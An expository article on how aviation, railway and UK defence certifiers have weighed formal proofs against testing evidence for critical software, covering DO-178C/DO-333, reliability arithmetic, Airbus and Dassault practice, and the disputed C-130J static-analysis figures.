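# How certifiers have weighed mathematical proof against testing evidence

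## What a proof and a test can each tell a certifier

Certification is the official approval that some technologies need before anyone may use them. An airliner needs it before it carries passengers, a signalling system before it sets routes for trains, and a passport's security chip before a government will rely on it. The certifier decides whether the evidence, most of which comes from developers and test laboratories, is enough for the intended use. In aviation, the certifier is a public authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For security products, it is a certification body, often one that works to an international standard called the Common Criteria. On railways, it is a national authority with an independent assessor.

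For software, most of that evidence comes from testing, in which engineers run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what it should have done. The alternative is a formal proof, a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by a computer, that a model or program has a stated property for every input the assumptions allow. A proof can therefore cover more inputs than anyone could test. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers, for example, has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need nearly six centuries to try them all.

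Developers have asked certifiers for certification credit, which means accepting a proof as meeting a required objective, so that they can drop the tests that used to meet it. Whether a certifier should agree depends on which part of the case for approval the proof supports, and on what purpose the tests served in that case besides trying inputs.

### From the outside world to the hardware

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the FAA certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. The agency considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The reason they give is that hazards lie in the world around the computer, so a number in memory can cause harm only through its physical effects, such as moving a control surface.

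Both authors, who have worked on critical software for decades, divide the traditional engineering process into eight steps. The table lists these steps alongside what proof and testing can each establish.

| Step | What the engineers do | What a proof can cover | What a test exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the aircraft or track, the weather, the sensors and their faults, the people | Nothing; a proof takes the description as given | The real surroundings, as far as trials reproduce them |
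| 2. System requirements | State what effect the system must have on that world | Contradictions between requirements in exact notation | The effect itself, in trials of the whole system |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Look for circumstances that could lead to harm | Nothing directly | Now and then, a hazard that nobody had listed |
| 4. Safety requirements | Set constraints and tolerable failure rates | Contradictions, as in step 2 | The constraints, in the situations tried |
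| 5. Requirements validation | Argue that the safety requirements deal with every hazard | Hazards already listed and modelled | Some of the same hazards, staged in trials |
| 6. System specification | Lay down how the system is to work | Agreement between this design and the safety requirements | Prototypes and simulations of the design |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Build the system and show that it meets the specification and safety requirements | Agreement between code and specification, for all allowed inputs | The finished program on its hardware, for the inputs tried |
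| 8. Assurance case | Join all the evidence into one argument for approval | The logic of single steps in the argument | Nothing; test results enter as evidence |

The argument in step 8 is also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

Step 7 has several links, which *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) traces for aircraft. Engineers refine the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements and a software architecture, then into source code, the text that programmers write. A compiler translates the source code into machine code, which the engineers load onto the target computer. Most proofs concern the source code. They carry over to the aircraft only if the compiler has preserved the proved property,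 which somebody has to show separately. Even then, the processor may not behave as its manual describes.

A test on the target computer exercises the compiler, the processor and the wiring together, without anyone having to model them. People tend to forget this when they compare testing with proof. Brown and colleagues, who were helping to draft aviation's guidance on the subject, expected proof to replace some tests of the machine code but thought testing that code would always remain mandatory.

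Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure at step 7, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, testing and static analysis (tools that inspect code without running it) and uses very little proof. They place the failures at step 5, often together with the steps before it. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes in which an automatic system acted on one faulty angle-of-attack sensor, a hazard the engineers had not dealt with.

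That record weakens the case for proof as a way to prevent accidents, since proof is strongest at the step that has not failed. It is a weaker objection to replacing tests with proof, where the question is whether proof does the same job as well or at lower cost. Cost was one of the industry's motives. According to Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, aircraft projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development work, and many engineers doubted that testing could keep up with growing complexity. The record also comes from aviation, where, unlike in security chips, nobody is searching for the one input that the testers missed.

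### What makes an analysis a proof

A proof needs a formal specification, which is a statement of what a program must do, written in a language with exact meaning. For a single function, the specification is often a contract. The precondition lists what must be true of the inputs when another part of the program calls the function, and the postcondition lists what must then be true of the output.

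Brown and colleagues sort formal analysis into three families:

- Deductive proof builds a mathematical argument that the program or model has the property, usually with the help of a theorem prover. Finding the argument can be hard or even impossible, but checking a finished one is usually trivial for a computer.
- Model checking explores every behaviour of a formal model. Where the property fails, the tool produces a counterexample that shows how. A large model can exceed its capacity.
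- Abstract interpretation works through a program in approximation, for instance by tracking the interval in which each variable must lie instead of its exact value. It suits general properties such as the absence of numeric overflow.

Brown and colleagues count a method as formal analysis only if it is sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. A sound tool may raise an alarm about a fault that cannot occur, or stop without an answer, and both happen often enough to annoy the engineers who use such tools. But it must not miss a violation. Many useful bug-finding tools are unsound in this sense, so a report of no bugs doesn't prove that there are none. Likewise, a passing test suite doesn't prove that the software behaves correctly on inputs outside the suite.

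Even when a proof method is sound, the prover that implements it is a program and may contain mistakes. Certifiers therefore also ask for tool qualification, which is evidence that a software tool is reliable enough to justify the certification credit given for its results.

### A correct function and a loose connector

Take a function in a train's protection system that works out how much track the train needs in order to stop. The engineers assume that the brakes take off at least half a metre per second of speed every second. At that rate a train moving at *v* metres per second needs *v*² metres. The contract has two lines:

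- Precondition: *v* is a whole number from 0 to 100.
- Postcondition: the result equals *v*².

The program multiplies *v* by itself and stores the answer in a 16-bit memory cell, which holds whole numbers up to 65,535 and starts again from zero after that. The proof of correctness is that if *v* is at most 100, then *v*² is at most 10,000, which fits in the cell. The stored number is therefore the true square for every allowed input.

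Now a connector works loose, and the speed sensor reports 256 while the train is moving at 60. The square of 256 is 65,536, one more than the cell can hold, so the function returns 0. The protection system therefore calculates a stopping distance of zero, when the train needs 3,600 metres to stop.

The proof is correct, but it covers only speeds up to 100, so it does not apply to 256. The precondition was an assumption about a sensor, not the code, and a proof takes its assumptions as given. Moy and Ledinot give the same example for avionics, the range of values from a sensor, and conclude that engineers must know, understand and justify every such assumption.

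A test would have caught the fault if somebody had pulled out the connector on a real train. But engineers mostly derive their tests from the requirements, so if no requirement mentions a broken sensor, there may be no such test. Aviation standards therefore require evidence about inputs outside the normal range as well as inside it. A proof can supply that too. If the engineer removes the upper limit from the precondition, the proof fails, a good tool gives a speed such as 256 as the counterexample, and the engineer puts a range check in front of the function. The weak point was the precondition, which is chosen by the engineer rather than the prover.

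The train can also overrun when every sensor is working. Suppose wet leaves on the rails reduce the braking to 0.3 metres per second every second. From a speed of 60 metres per second the train then needs 6,000 metres to stop, but the function returns 3,600, as its contract requires. This is a requirement error, a fault in what engineers asked the system to do rather than in how the system did it. Anyone judging a proof therefore has to find out exactly what it established and what it assumed and, after a failure, whether the proof covered the cause.

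### How much a clean test record shows

Testing has a limit of its own, and it comes from arithmetic. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then *e*^(−λ*T*). To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, one looks for the rate at which a clean run of that length would have had only a 5% chance:

*e*^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*.

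NASA's electronic parts programme, NEPP (2023), gives the general form of the calculation, in which testing *n* copies together counts as *n* times the hours. One copy that runs for a year without failing therefore supports only the claim that failures occur, on average, no more than once every four months.

Certifiers of critical systems want far more than that. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give the most frequently quoted figure as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from just one of its many critical systems. The figure officially excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable wherever the rest of the risk is quantified.

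By the 3/*T* rule, showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need about 342 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite a target a thousand times stricter for a processor in urban trains.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion in the same year by calculating how long testers would have to wait for a single failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the wait would be over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Flight computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli note that the budget rarely allows more than ten.

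They also examined the obvious ways to avoid such a test. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, removing six bugs cut one program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to below 0.001. On the fitted trend, though, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take some 340,000 years. Another way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. The calculated reliability is high enough if the versions fail independently, but in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough in a particular system would require the same impossible test.

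Littlewood and Strigini treated confidence in a system's reliability as a degree of belief. An observer who starts in complete ignorance and sees *t* hours without failure should give even odds that the next *t* hours will also pass without one. Someone with good prior reasons for confidence can conclude more, but the extra confidence comes from those reasons. To reach a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer must in effect have believed in the million from the start. A proof is one candidate for such a reason, though how much confidence it adds has to be calculated separately.

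The bound is most restrictive for systems that make many decisions a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could show in 16 days that a program meets the aviation target if it receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to run. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot save time this way. Ordinary testing is still useful, because the bound applies to tests that imitate real use, whereas most certification tests are meant to find mistakes, and they do. But those tests cannot show that a system meets a reliability target. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also describes demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way as very difficult.

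### What lies outside every proof

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli observe that it is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Even a complete proof that software meets its specification does not show that the specification is right or that the proof's assumptions are true.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a proof establishes from what approval requires. A proof establishes that a program satisfies its recorded requirements under a model of its surroundings. Tests leave a gap in the evidence for this claim, and a sound proof closes it. Approval requires that the program will do what people want in the actual world. Even with a sound proof, the recorded requirements may differ from what people want, and the model may differ from the world. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing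 world nobody can generally certify that either of these gaps is closed. Engineers can narrow them, for example with evidence from service.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software, most of which AI coding agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The prover established all 49,280 statements it was given, but one component, for encrypted remote login, combined two ingredients of its secret keys in the wrong order. The opening exchange with another program appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed. The proofs for that component ruled out run-time errors such as overflow, but nobody had specified the order of the ingredients, so the prover could not detect the mistake. Philipp found it by running the software against OpenSSH, a widely used program based on an independent reading of the same standard.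 That independence matters more than the number of tests. Philipp warns that when one agent writes both a program and its tests, a single misreading of the standard can affect both, and the tests will still pass.

Specifications that do address a program's function can also be too weak. According to *DafnyCert* (2026), a tool called IronSpec uncovered ten specification bugs in six systems with finished proofs. In each case, an incorrect program could still pass.

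Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with proof. The first is that the proof may contain an error, a risk they expected better techniques to reduce greatly. The second, which they thought more fundamental, is that the formal description may not match the real product. Other engineers face the same mismatch, but they can compensate for it. A bridge designer who distrusts the load figures, for example, adds steel. Software has no general equivalent, because a program that handles 100 correctly may fail at 256 with no warning at the values in between. The closest substitute is a guard, a small separate program that monitors a few physical quantities and intervenes when they leave the safe region. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards for this purpose. A guard is often simple enough to prove correct, but it also reads its sensors through connectors, so its formal description may not match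 the real product either.

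## Aircraft software: the rules that let proof replace tests

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178, covers only step 7 of the process described above, where engineers build the software and show that it meets its requirements. The engineers take as given the system requirements, including those for safety, that come from earlier steps. Joyce points out in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) that DO-178 is therefore not a safety standard. RTCA, a US standards body, publishes DO-178, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent text as ED-12.

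### From negotiation to a written rule

The 1992 edition, DO-178B, lists objectives and lets developers choose how to work. Software at Level A, the strictest assurance level, must meet 66 of them. Developers can meet the objectives for requirements, design and source code by review or analysis, but for machine code DO-178B provides only for testing. It briefly mentions formal methods as a possible alternative. Developers therefore had to persuade the certifier to give credit for a proof, and one user of the standard complained that there were no objective criteria for evaluating such a project. Airbus won credit for proofs on its A380 airliner, though Joyce reports that persuading the authorities was apparently not trivial.

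In December 2004 RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee to revise the standard. Its members saw no need to make approval harder and set out to modernise the text "without raising the bar", according to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012). Joyce sat on the subgroup for formal methods with engineers from Airbus, Dassault Aviation and several toolmakers, and staff of the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). So the companies that wanted credit for proofs helped write the conditions for it, as did the authorities that would have to grant it.

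The new edition, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. A developer can now use proof for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many. The supplement applies only where formal analysis replaces some testing, so a developer who runs a prover as an extra precaution and keeps every test does not have to follow it.

The FAA recognised both documents in July 2013. The current texts are the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which the two authorities harmonised as far as they could. Both texts describe DO-178C and its supplements as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one. EASA will approve an alternative if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety. Neither authority lets a developer use a supplement on its own. The developer's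 plan must state which objectives from each document apply to each software component.

These rules are unlikely to change soon. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that the committee approved updates to three documents, which cover tool qualification, model-based development and supporting information. EUROCAE's *WG-117*, the public programme of the working group in charge, lists target dates in 2029 and 2030 for these updates and no revision of DO-178C or DO-333. The FAA (2025) has listed a possible new edition of its circular, but in connection with off-the-shelf and open-source software, not proof.

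### What engineers learn from coverage

Under DO-178, developers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, the share of the code those tests exercised. Higher assurance levels require more thorough coverage. At Level C, every statement must run at least once. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

Coverage figures don't apply to a proof, because a prover doesn't run the program. Brown and colleagues therefore considered why engineers measure coverage. If some code never ran during testing, either the testers missed a case, nobody wrote down the requirement that the code serves, or the code is dead or switched off in this version of the product. Measuring coverage thus checks the requirements as well as the tests.

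In the earlier example, the stopping-distance function's contract requires it to return *v*² for speeds up to 100. Suppose a programmer has left in a few lines that erase the train's log of brake faults when *v* is 73. Testers working from the contract might try 0, 1, 50 and 100. The coverage report would then show that those lines never ran, and somebody would investigate. A prover that checks only the result would find nothing wrong, because the function still returns 5,329 when *v* is 73.

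DO-333 therefore requires four activities in place of structural coverage analysis. One is to verify every requirement and justify every assumption. A proved requirement needs no further test cases as long as the proof's assumptions hold, such as the assumed range of a sensor. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a booklet from the company that makes the tools for the SPARK language, also counts as assumptions any statements in the code that the prover could not establish, perhaps because they involve parts written in another language. AdaCore suggests checking these by testing or review, so some tests may still be needed.

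The developer must also show that the set of requirements is complete, because a prover cannot check a requirement that nobody wrote. Complete here means only that every input condition has a specified output and every output has specified input conditions. If a contract divides the inputs into cases, a tool can check that the cases leave no gap and do not overlap. In the guidance that Brown and colleagues describe, a developer who cannot demonstrate completeness has to go back to measuring structural coverage. A set that passes may still lack something important, as the stopping distance contract does when it gives an output for every allowed speed but does not account for wet leaves.

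Data-flow analysis can detect the code that erases the fault log. For each function, the engineer lists the data it may read and the data it may change, and a tool compares the list with the code. The stopping-distance function should read *v* and change nothing except its result, so the tool reports the write to the fault log without anyone having to think of the number 73.

That leaves extraneous code, which serves no requirement. It includes dead code, which is there by mistake and which no input can reach. Developers who replace tests with proof have to look for extraneous code by review, or by some analysis other than a formal one. Moy and Ledinot trace this rule to computability theory, which implies that any tool practical enough to use will miss some extraneous code, and to DO-178C's ban on unsound tools. Testing makes dead code easier to find, because the coverage report shows it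 with everything else that did not run.

Joyce doubted that all this would work. Engineers did not commonly use formal methods to detect unintended functions, and some of the subgroup were unsure how they could practically do so. Without a workable substitute for coverage analysis, a developer might have to do almost as much testing as before. The subgroup also concluded that a developer could in practice establish coverage of a component by proof or by tests, but not by a mixture of the two.

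AdaCore recommends using the software architecture to separate the components to be proved from those to be tested. This is possible because SPARK proves each function on the assumption that the functions it calls fulfil their contracts, and testers can check those same contracts while the program runs. But if a function has only been tested, the proofs that rely on it assume that it fulfils its contract, so they are no more reliable than its tests.

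### The model, the compiler and the prover

A proof concerns a formal model, which is usually simpler than the thing it describes. Under DO-333 the developer must show that the model is a conservative representation, meaning that whatever is true of the model is also true of the original. Joyce gives an example of how a simplification can break this rule. A controller switches power on and off in response to three inputs, *x*, *y* and *z*, and an engineer leaves *y* out of the model. In the model, once *z* switches the power off, it stays off until the next *x*. In the real controller *y* can also switch it on, so a prover would confirm a statement that is false for the controller. A conservative model would let the power come on at any time after *z*. The engineer could prove less about that model, but everything proved would hold for the controller. Joyce saw no clear answer to what a certifier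 should accept as evidence that a model is conservative.

A proof about source code does not check the compiler, so DO-333 adds an objective requiring the developer to show that the proved properties still hold in the machine code. Moy and Ledinot say that developers rarely qualify the compiler because it takes so much effort. Developers can instead trace the machine code back to the source and account for every difference. AdaCore calls the matter "an open topic" and suggests another method, running the integration tests with the contracts switched on as checks. If the compiler had mistranslated a proved function, a contract would very probably fail. *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) adds a second run with the contracts switched off. If the outputs match, the checks have probably not changed how the compiler treats the rest of the code.

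AdaCore admits that running tests for this purpose may seem to defeat the point of replacing them, but replies that these runs only confirm the proof and that nobody has to write tests for each low-level requirement. That is a fair answer about effort, but the evidence linking source code to machine code still comes from a sample of runs, whereas the proof of the source code covers every allowed input. Developers could avoid this problem by using a compiler with its own proof of correctness, such as CompCert, or by proving the machine code directly. *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives* (O'Halloran and Tudor, 2017) describes a proof of concept for the second approach.

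Many tests on the target hardware are still required. Formal analysis of the machine code can replace measurements of a few properties, such as a program's longest possible running time or maximum stack use. But the whole program must still be tested against its high-level requirements, and the software and hardware must still be tested together. AdaCore notes that functional tests of the overall system are always required, even in DO-333's worked example of a proof.

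The prover needs to be qualified as a tool, for which DO-178C refers to a companion document, DO-330. DO-330 sets five levels of qualification according to how a tool could harm the product. A program that generates flight code can put an error into the aircraft, so it faces stricter demands than a prover, which can at worst fail to detect one. AdaCore assumes the lowest level for its own prover. When DO-333 appeared, developers had rarely qualified formal tools. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a feasibility study that the avionics maker Rockwell Collins carried out from 2014 to 2016 with encouragement from the FAA. NASA paid for a parallel study by Kestrel Technology and Honeywell.

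### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus had started long before. Since 2001 one of its groups has been moving formal tools from research into the teams that write avionics software. The company uses a method called unit proof in place of unit testing, where engineers test each function by itself. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include Hervé Delseny of Airbus, report that it has replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. The work runs as follows:

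1. During detailed design, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract, with a precondition, a postcondition and the data flow between inputs and outputs.
2. An engineer writes the function in the C language.
3. The proof tool extracts the data flow and control flow from the C code, and an engineer compares them with the design.
4. The tool tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract, and an engineer analyses the results.
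5. Engineers analyse the machine code, including the effects of the compiler's settings, to make sure that the proved properties still hold.
6. Engineers test the integrated software against the high-level requirements, which are in ordinary language. These tests also cover timing and the hardware.

The worked example in DO-333 uses Caveat, the prover that Airbus used on the A380, and AdaCore has rewritten the example in SPARK. A procedure checks a zone of flash memory, which in AdaCore's version holds 1,024 words. If every word has the expected value, the procedure must return "OK" and an index for "no error". If any word differs, it must return "not OK" and an index for a flash failure. The zone has 2^32,768 possible contents, a number with nearly 10,000 digits, and the contract covers all of them because exactly one of the two cases applies to each.

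The prover handles them all with a loop invariant, a statement that must hold on each pass through a loop. Here the invariant is that every word checked so far has the expected value. If the loop reaches the end, the invariant covers every word in the zone, so "OK" is correct. If the procedure finds a wrong word, it stops and returns "not OK", which is correct because the zone contains that word.

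AdaCore's version also shows why people need to check that a contract is complete. The procedure fills in a failure record with five fields, but the postcondition constrains only one, the index. The code writes diagnostic values into the other four, but it would pass the same proof if it wrote nonsense there. To catch such gaps, Airbus engineers read each contract and check that it specifies the value of every output under every condition. They also review the source code for unreachable lines, as DO-333 requires.

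Airbus proves that each C function fulfils its low-level contract. The proof assumes that the contracts correctly refine the high-level requirements and that the compiler preserves the code's meaning, and the company checks these assumptions by review, analysis and integration testing. According to Moy and Ledinot, unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra analysis, mainly because the tool can repeat the proofs automatically when engineers change the software. They give no figures for the effort saved or the errors either method found.

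The accident record also cannot settle whether proof or testing is better. The industry achieved its clean record at step 7 with very little proof, so more proof could not have improved that record.

### Robustness at Dassault

Low-level testing under DO-178 has two laborious parts. Normal-range tests use the inputs the designers expect, and robustness tests use abnormal ones. Airbus replaced both with proof, except for the tests that check for run-time errors such as overflow. Dassault Aviation has experimented with proof since 2004 on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. It concentrated on robustness, including run-time errors.

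Dassault's engineers draw the control laws as a graphical model, and a code generator turns the model into C. The units they analyse average about 50,000 lines. The code must be free of run-time errors, and a few hundred assertions must hold for both normal and abnormal inputs. About 90% of these assertions require a value to stay within an interval, typically because a library function works only for arguments in that interval.

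The analysis starts with input intervals, which the engineers widen to include abnormal values. Abstract interpretation then carries the intervals through the program and compares them with the assertions. This proves about 85% of the assertions, and deductive proof handles the rest. One technique may not be enough. For example, suppose the code takes the square root of *x* − *y*, where *x* lies between 0 and 50 and *y* between 0 and 20. From the intervals alone, the difference could be anything from −20 to 50, so the tool raises an alarm. If an earlier line ensures that *y* is no greater than *x*, a deductive prover can use that fact to show that the difference is never negative.

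Dassault saves effort by reusing the automatic analysis across releases. Checking the design rules and assertions by hand took about one person-month per release. Setting up the automatic analysis also takes an expert about a person-month, including adding assertions about the results of the more complicated numerical functions, so Dassault saves nothing on the first release. After that, the engineers who verify the model can rerun the analysis themselves and save roughly a person-month each time, until a major change to the algorithms means they need the expert again.

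Dassault had never run the robustness tests that Moy and Ledinot say this replaces. It had judged that designing test cases to break internal assertions would be costly and inconclusive, and had relied on manual analysis instead. The comparison is therefore between a tool and a human reviewer. It supports the claim that proof can take over tedious work on large flight control programs, but does not show how proof compares with testing at finding faults.

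### How many developers claim the credit

NASA expected the industry to need more guidance than DO-333 gave, and in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to provide some. In *DO-333 Certification Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller (2014) applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a dual-channel flight guidance system to show what evidence each technique could produce for which objectives. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents the work as an aid to developers and certifiers, not as a complete certification effort. The work shows that engineers can produce the evidence on a realistic design, but no certifier had to decide whether to approve an aircraft based on that evidence.

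Five years after DO-178C came out, Moy wrote that no avionics certification project had acknowledged using DO-333, which he attributed to a lack of general consensus on how to apply it. Moy manages the SPARK product at AdaCore, so he is unlikely to be biased against formal methods, and in the same article he described certifiers in the United States and Europe as favourable to developers who use them. He could cite only older uses, namely the proofs on the A380 and SPARK on the C-130J military transport.

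Evidence from the 2020s is indirect. RTCA and EUROCAE jointly run the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group that answers questions about DO-178C and its companion documents. Of the forum's 26 public papers, ten deal only with tool qualification and two only with DO-333. Of those two, *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains which objectives apply when a developer uses proof on machine code, and *FTP1033* (2022) corrects missing cross-references. The small number suggests that DO-333 has few users, because people who apply a difficult document usually have questions about it, though a well-written supplement would also attract few questions.

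A lack of published reports is weak evidence in this industry anyway. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, which describes trials at Rockwell Collins, notes that companies have less need than researchers to publicise their use of formal methods. Most of the public information comes from Airbus, Dassault, Rockwell Collins and AdaCore, which all had an interest in showing that the methods work. A company that tried proof and gave it up has little reason to write about it. Some companies may also be replacing tests with proofs without using DO-333. Both the FAA and EASA let a developer keep an established DO-178B process for new software, including any formal methods in it, if the authority accepted that process on an earlier certified project and the developer has not significantly changed it.

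## British military software: proof and analysis compared with testing

Civil aviation regulators let developers offer proof in place of some tests. In 1991 the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD), which buys military equipment and also regulates the airworthiness of its own aircraft, went further by requiring both proof and testing for safety-critical software. Few projects complied, but the policy led to some of the rare figures comparing proof with testing.

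### A requirement that few projects met

The MoD released Defence Standard 00-55 as a draft in 1989 and as an interim standard in April 1991. According to Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, developers had to write a formal specification and carry out proofs about both it and the code. They also had to analyse the code's information flow, timing and memory use, and have independent engineers verify the work. Suppliers complained that existing technology could not support so much formality. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* traces how the standard became the main forum for Britain's argument about formal methods.

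The MoD fell back on static analysis of finished code by independent teams. Andy German, whose group at the defence company QinetiQ gave the MoD independent advice on certification, explained why in CrossTalk (2003), a US journal of defence software. Some of the aircraft then entering service dated from the late 1970s, before the standard existed and when proof tools were poor. Newer projects had short schedules and bought ready-made components, and the civil authorities who approved such components only suggested that developers consider formal methods. German thought analysing the finished code was the only reasonable option left, though analysis costs least when developers do it as they write the code.

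In April 2005 the MoD declared 00-55 obsolete, and a companion standard, 00-56, now carried the main requirement. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes that requirement as a structured argument supported by diverse evidence, or a safety case. A supplier who wanted to replace tests with proof could try to justify doing so in the argument. *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards*, by Galloway and Paige, offers a template for that justification.

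But guidance on how to satisfy 00-56 for software "proved elusive" (Jolliffe 2014, *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*), and engineers kept downloading the obsolete 00-55. The MoD decided to bring it back in a different form. Suppliers now choose an open standard that meets the MoD's objectives, and the MoD gives DO-178 and IEC 61508 as examples. The current edition is *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021). A supplier who chooses DO-178C is therefore no longer required to provide mathematical proof.

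### How SPARK works

Both British cases with published figures involve SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada that Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings of Southampton University first formalised in 1988. Its designers left out pointers, recursion and other features that make a program's meaning ambiguous or its memory use hard to predict. Programmers use annotations, which an Ada compiler ignores, to write the data-flow lists described earlier, and they add contracts if they want to prove more.

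A tool called the Examiner checks the flow of data automatically and reports, for example, a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. For a proof, the Examiner works backwards from the postcondition through the code to produce verification conditions, logical statements that must be true for the code to fulfil its contract. In the stopping-distance function described earlier, the code computes *v* × *v*, so the tool puts that expression in place of the result. The condition is that for any *v* from 0 to 100, *v* × *v* equals *v*² and does not exceed 65,535. A second tool, the Simplifier, proves the easy conditions, and engineers work through the rest with an interactive proof checker.

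Developers have to choose SPARK early. Chapman describes a control system whose developers wrote ordinary Ada and planned to satisfy the regulator by converting it to SPARK after testing. Their code generator had produced code that broke SPARK's rules, the conversion forced late changes, and the integrated system failed to meet its requirements.

### The C-130J analysis

When Britain ordered the Lockheed C-130J transport, the MoD asked for extensive static analysis on top of DO-178B. Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems shared the work. German later reported results for programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines, with functions ranging from anti-skid braking to flight control. The table gives the number of anomalies the analysts recorded per thousand lines for four of the languages.

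| Language | Worst program | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (generated automatically) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (generated automatically) |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share held for Ada, the Ada code would average one safety-related anomaly per 4,000 lines.

German also compared Level A code with code built to Level B of DO-178B, which requires less thorough coverage, and found no significant difference in anomaly rates. Code at both levels also contained surprising amounts of dead code. German concluded that even the most extensive testing misses the anomalies that static analysis finds. If German was right, certifiers were requiring expensive tests that brought little benefit.

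The article reports less favourable results for mathematical analysis and proof than for code review. Independent engineers found about 60% of the anomalies by reading the code, which German called the most effective technique. Working out mathematically what each path through the code does cost the most relative to the share of anomalies it found. Fully proving code against a formal specification proceeded at about five lines per person per day.

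### An objection from one of the analysts

Dewi Daniels led one of the teams at Lloyd's Register and spent six months at Lockheed writing part of the aircraft's safety case. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Daniels (2019) argued that no conclusions about testing under DO-178B can be drawn from the figures.

The main reason is that the analysts examined the code before its developers had tested it, because the schedule was tight. German seems to have assumed that all of the code had passed the final DO-178B audit, but most of it had not been through the verification process. Coverage tests cannot lower a program's anomaly rate before anyone has run them, so Level A code would naturally look like Level B code. The timing also explains the dead code, which testers usually find by measuring coverage.

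Daniels also objected to how anomalies were counted. The analysts sorted them into about seven categories, from defects that could cause a catastrophic failure to spelling mistakes in documents, and the published rates include every category.

Daniels personally analysed the C program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines, the worst figure in the table. Its supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write the code. The design did not match the requirements, and the code did not match the design. The engineer who reviewed the program for certification rejected it, and Lockheed bought a replacement from another company.

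This account rests on memory more than twenty years after the event, and it has varied a little. In *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (2014), Daniels wrote only that "in many cases" the analysis came before testing was complete. When Chapman asked in 2019 whether all the code was untested, Daniels acknowledged that some of it might have been fully verified.

*SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, conflicts with Daniels's account. It dates the Aerosystems analysis after certification and reports safety-critical errors in code already certified to Level A. Praxis sold tools for the SPARK language, so it had a commercial motive for promoting it. Daniels had helped to develop the SPARK Examiner and later worked for Praxis, so he had no obvious motive for playing down evidence in SPARK's favour. Granville and Harrison (1998) described the lessons of the assessment while the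 MoD was still waiting for the aircraft. This fits Daniels's account but does not rule out Praxis's, because an aircraft can be certified before it is delivered.

German's table does not separate tested from untested code, so the comparison of Level A with Level B is not evidence for or against coverage testing. Martyn Thomas, who had cited the analysis against such testing a few messages earlier, accepted the point. He wrote in *Thorough Test Suite?* (Thomas, 2019) that the article "certainly misled me" and asked whether its publisher should withdraw it.

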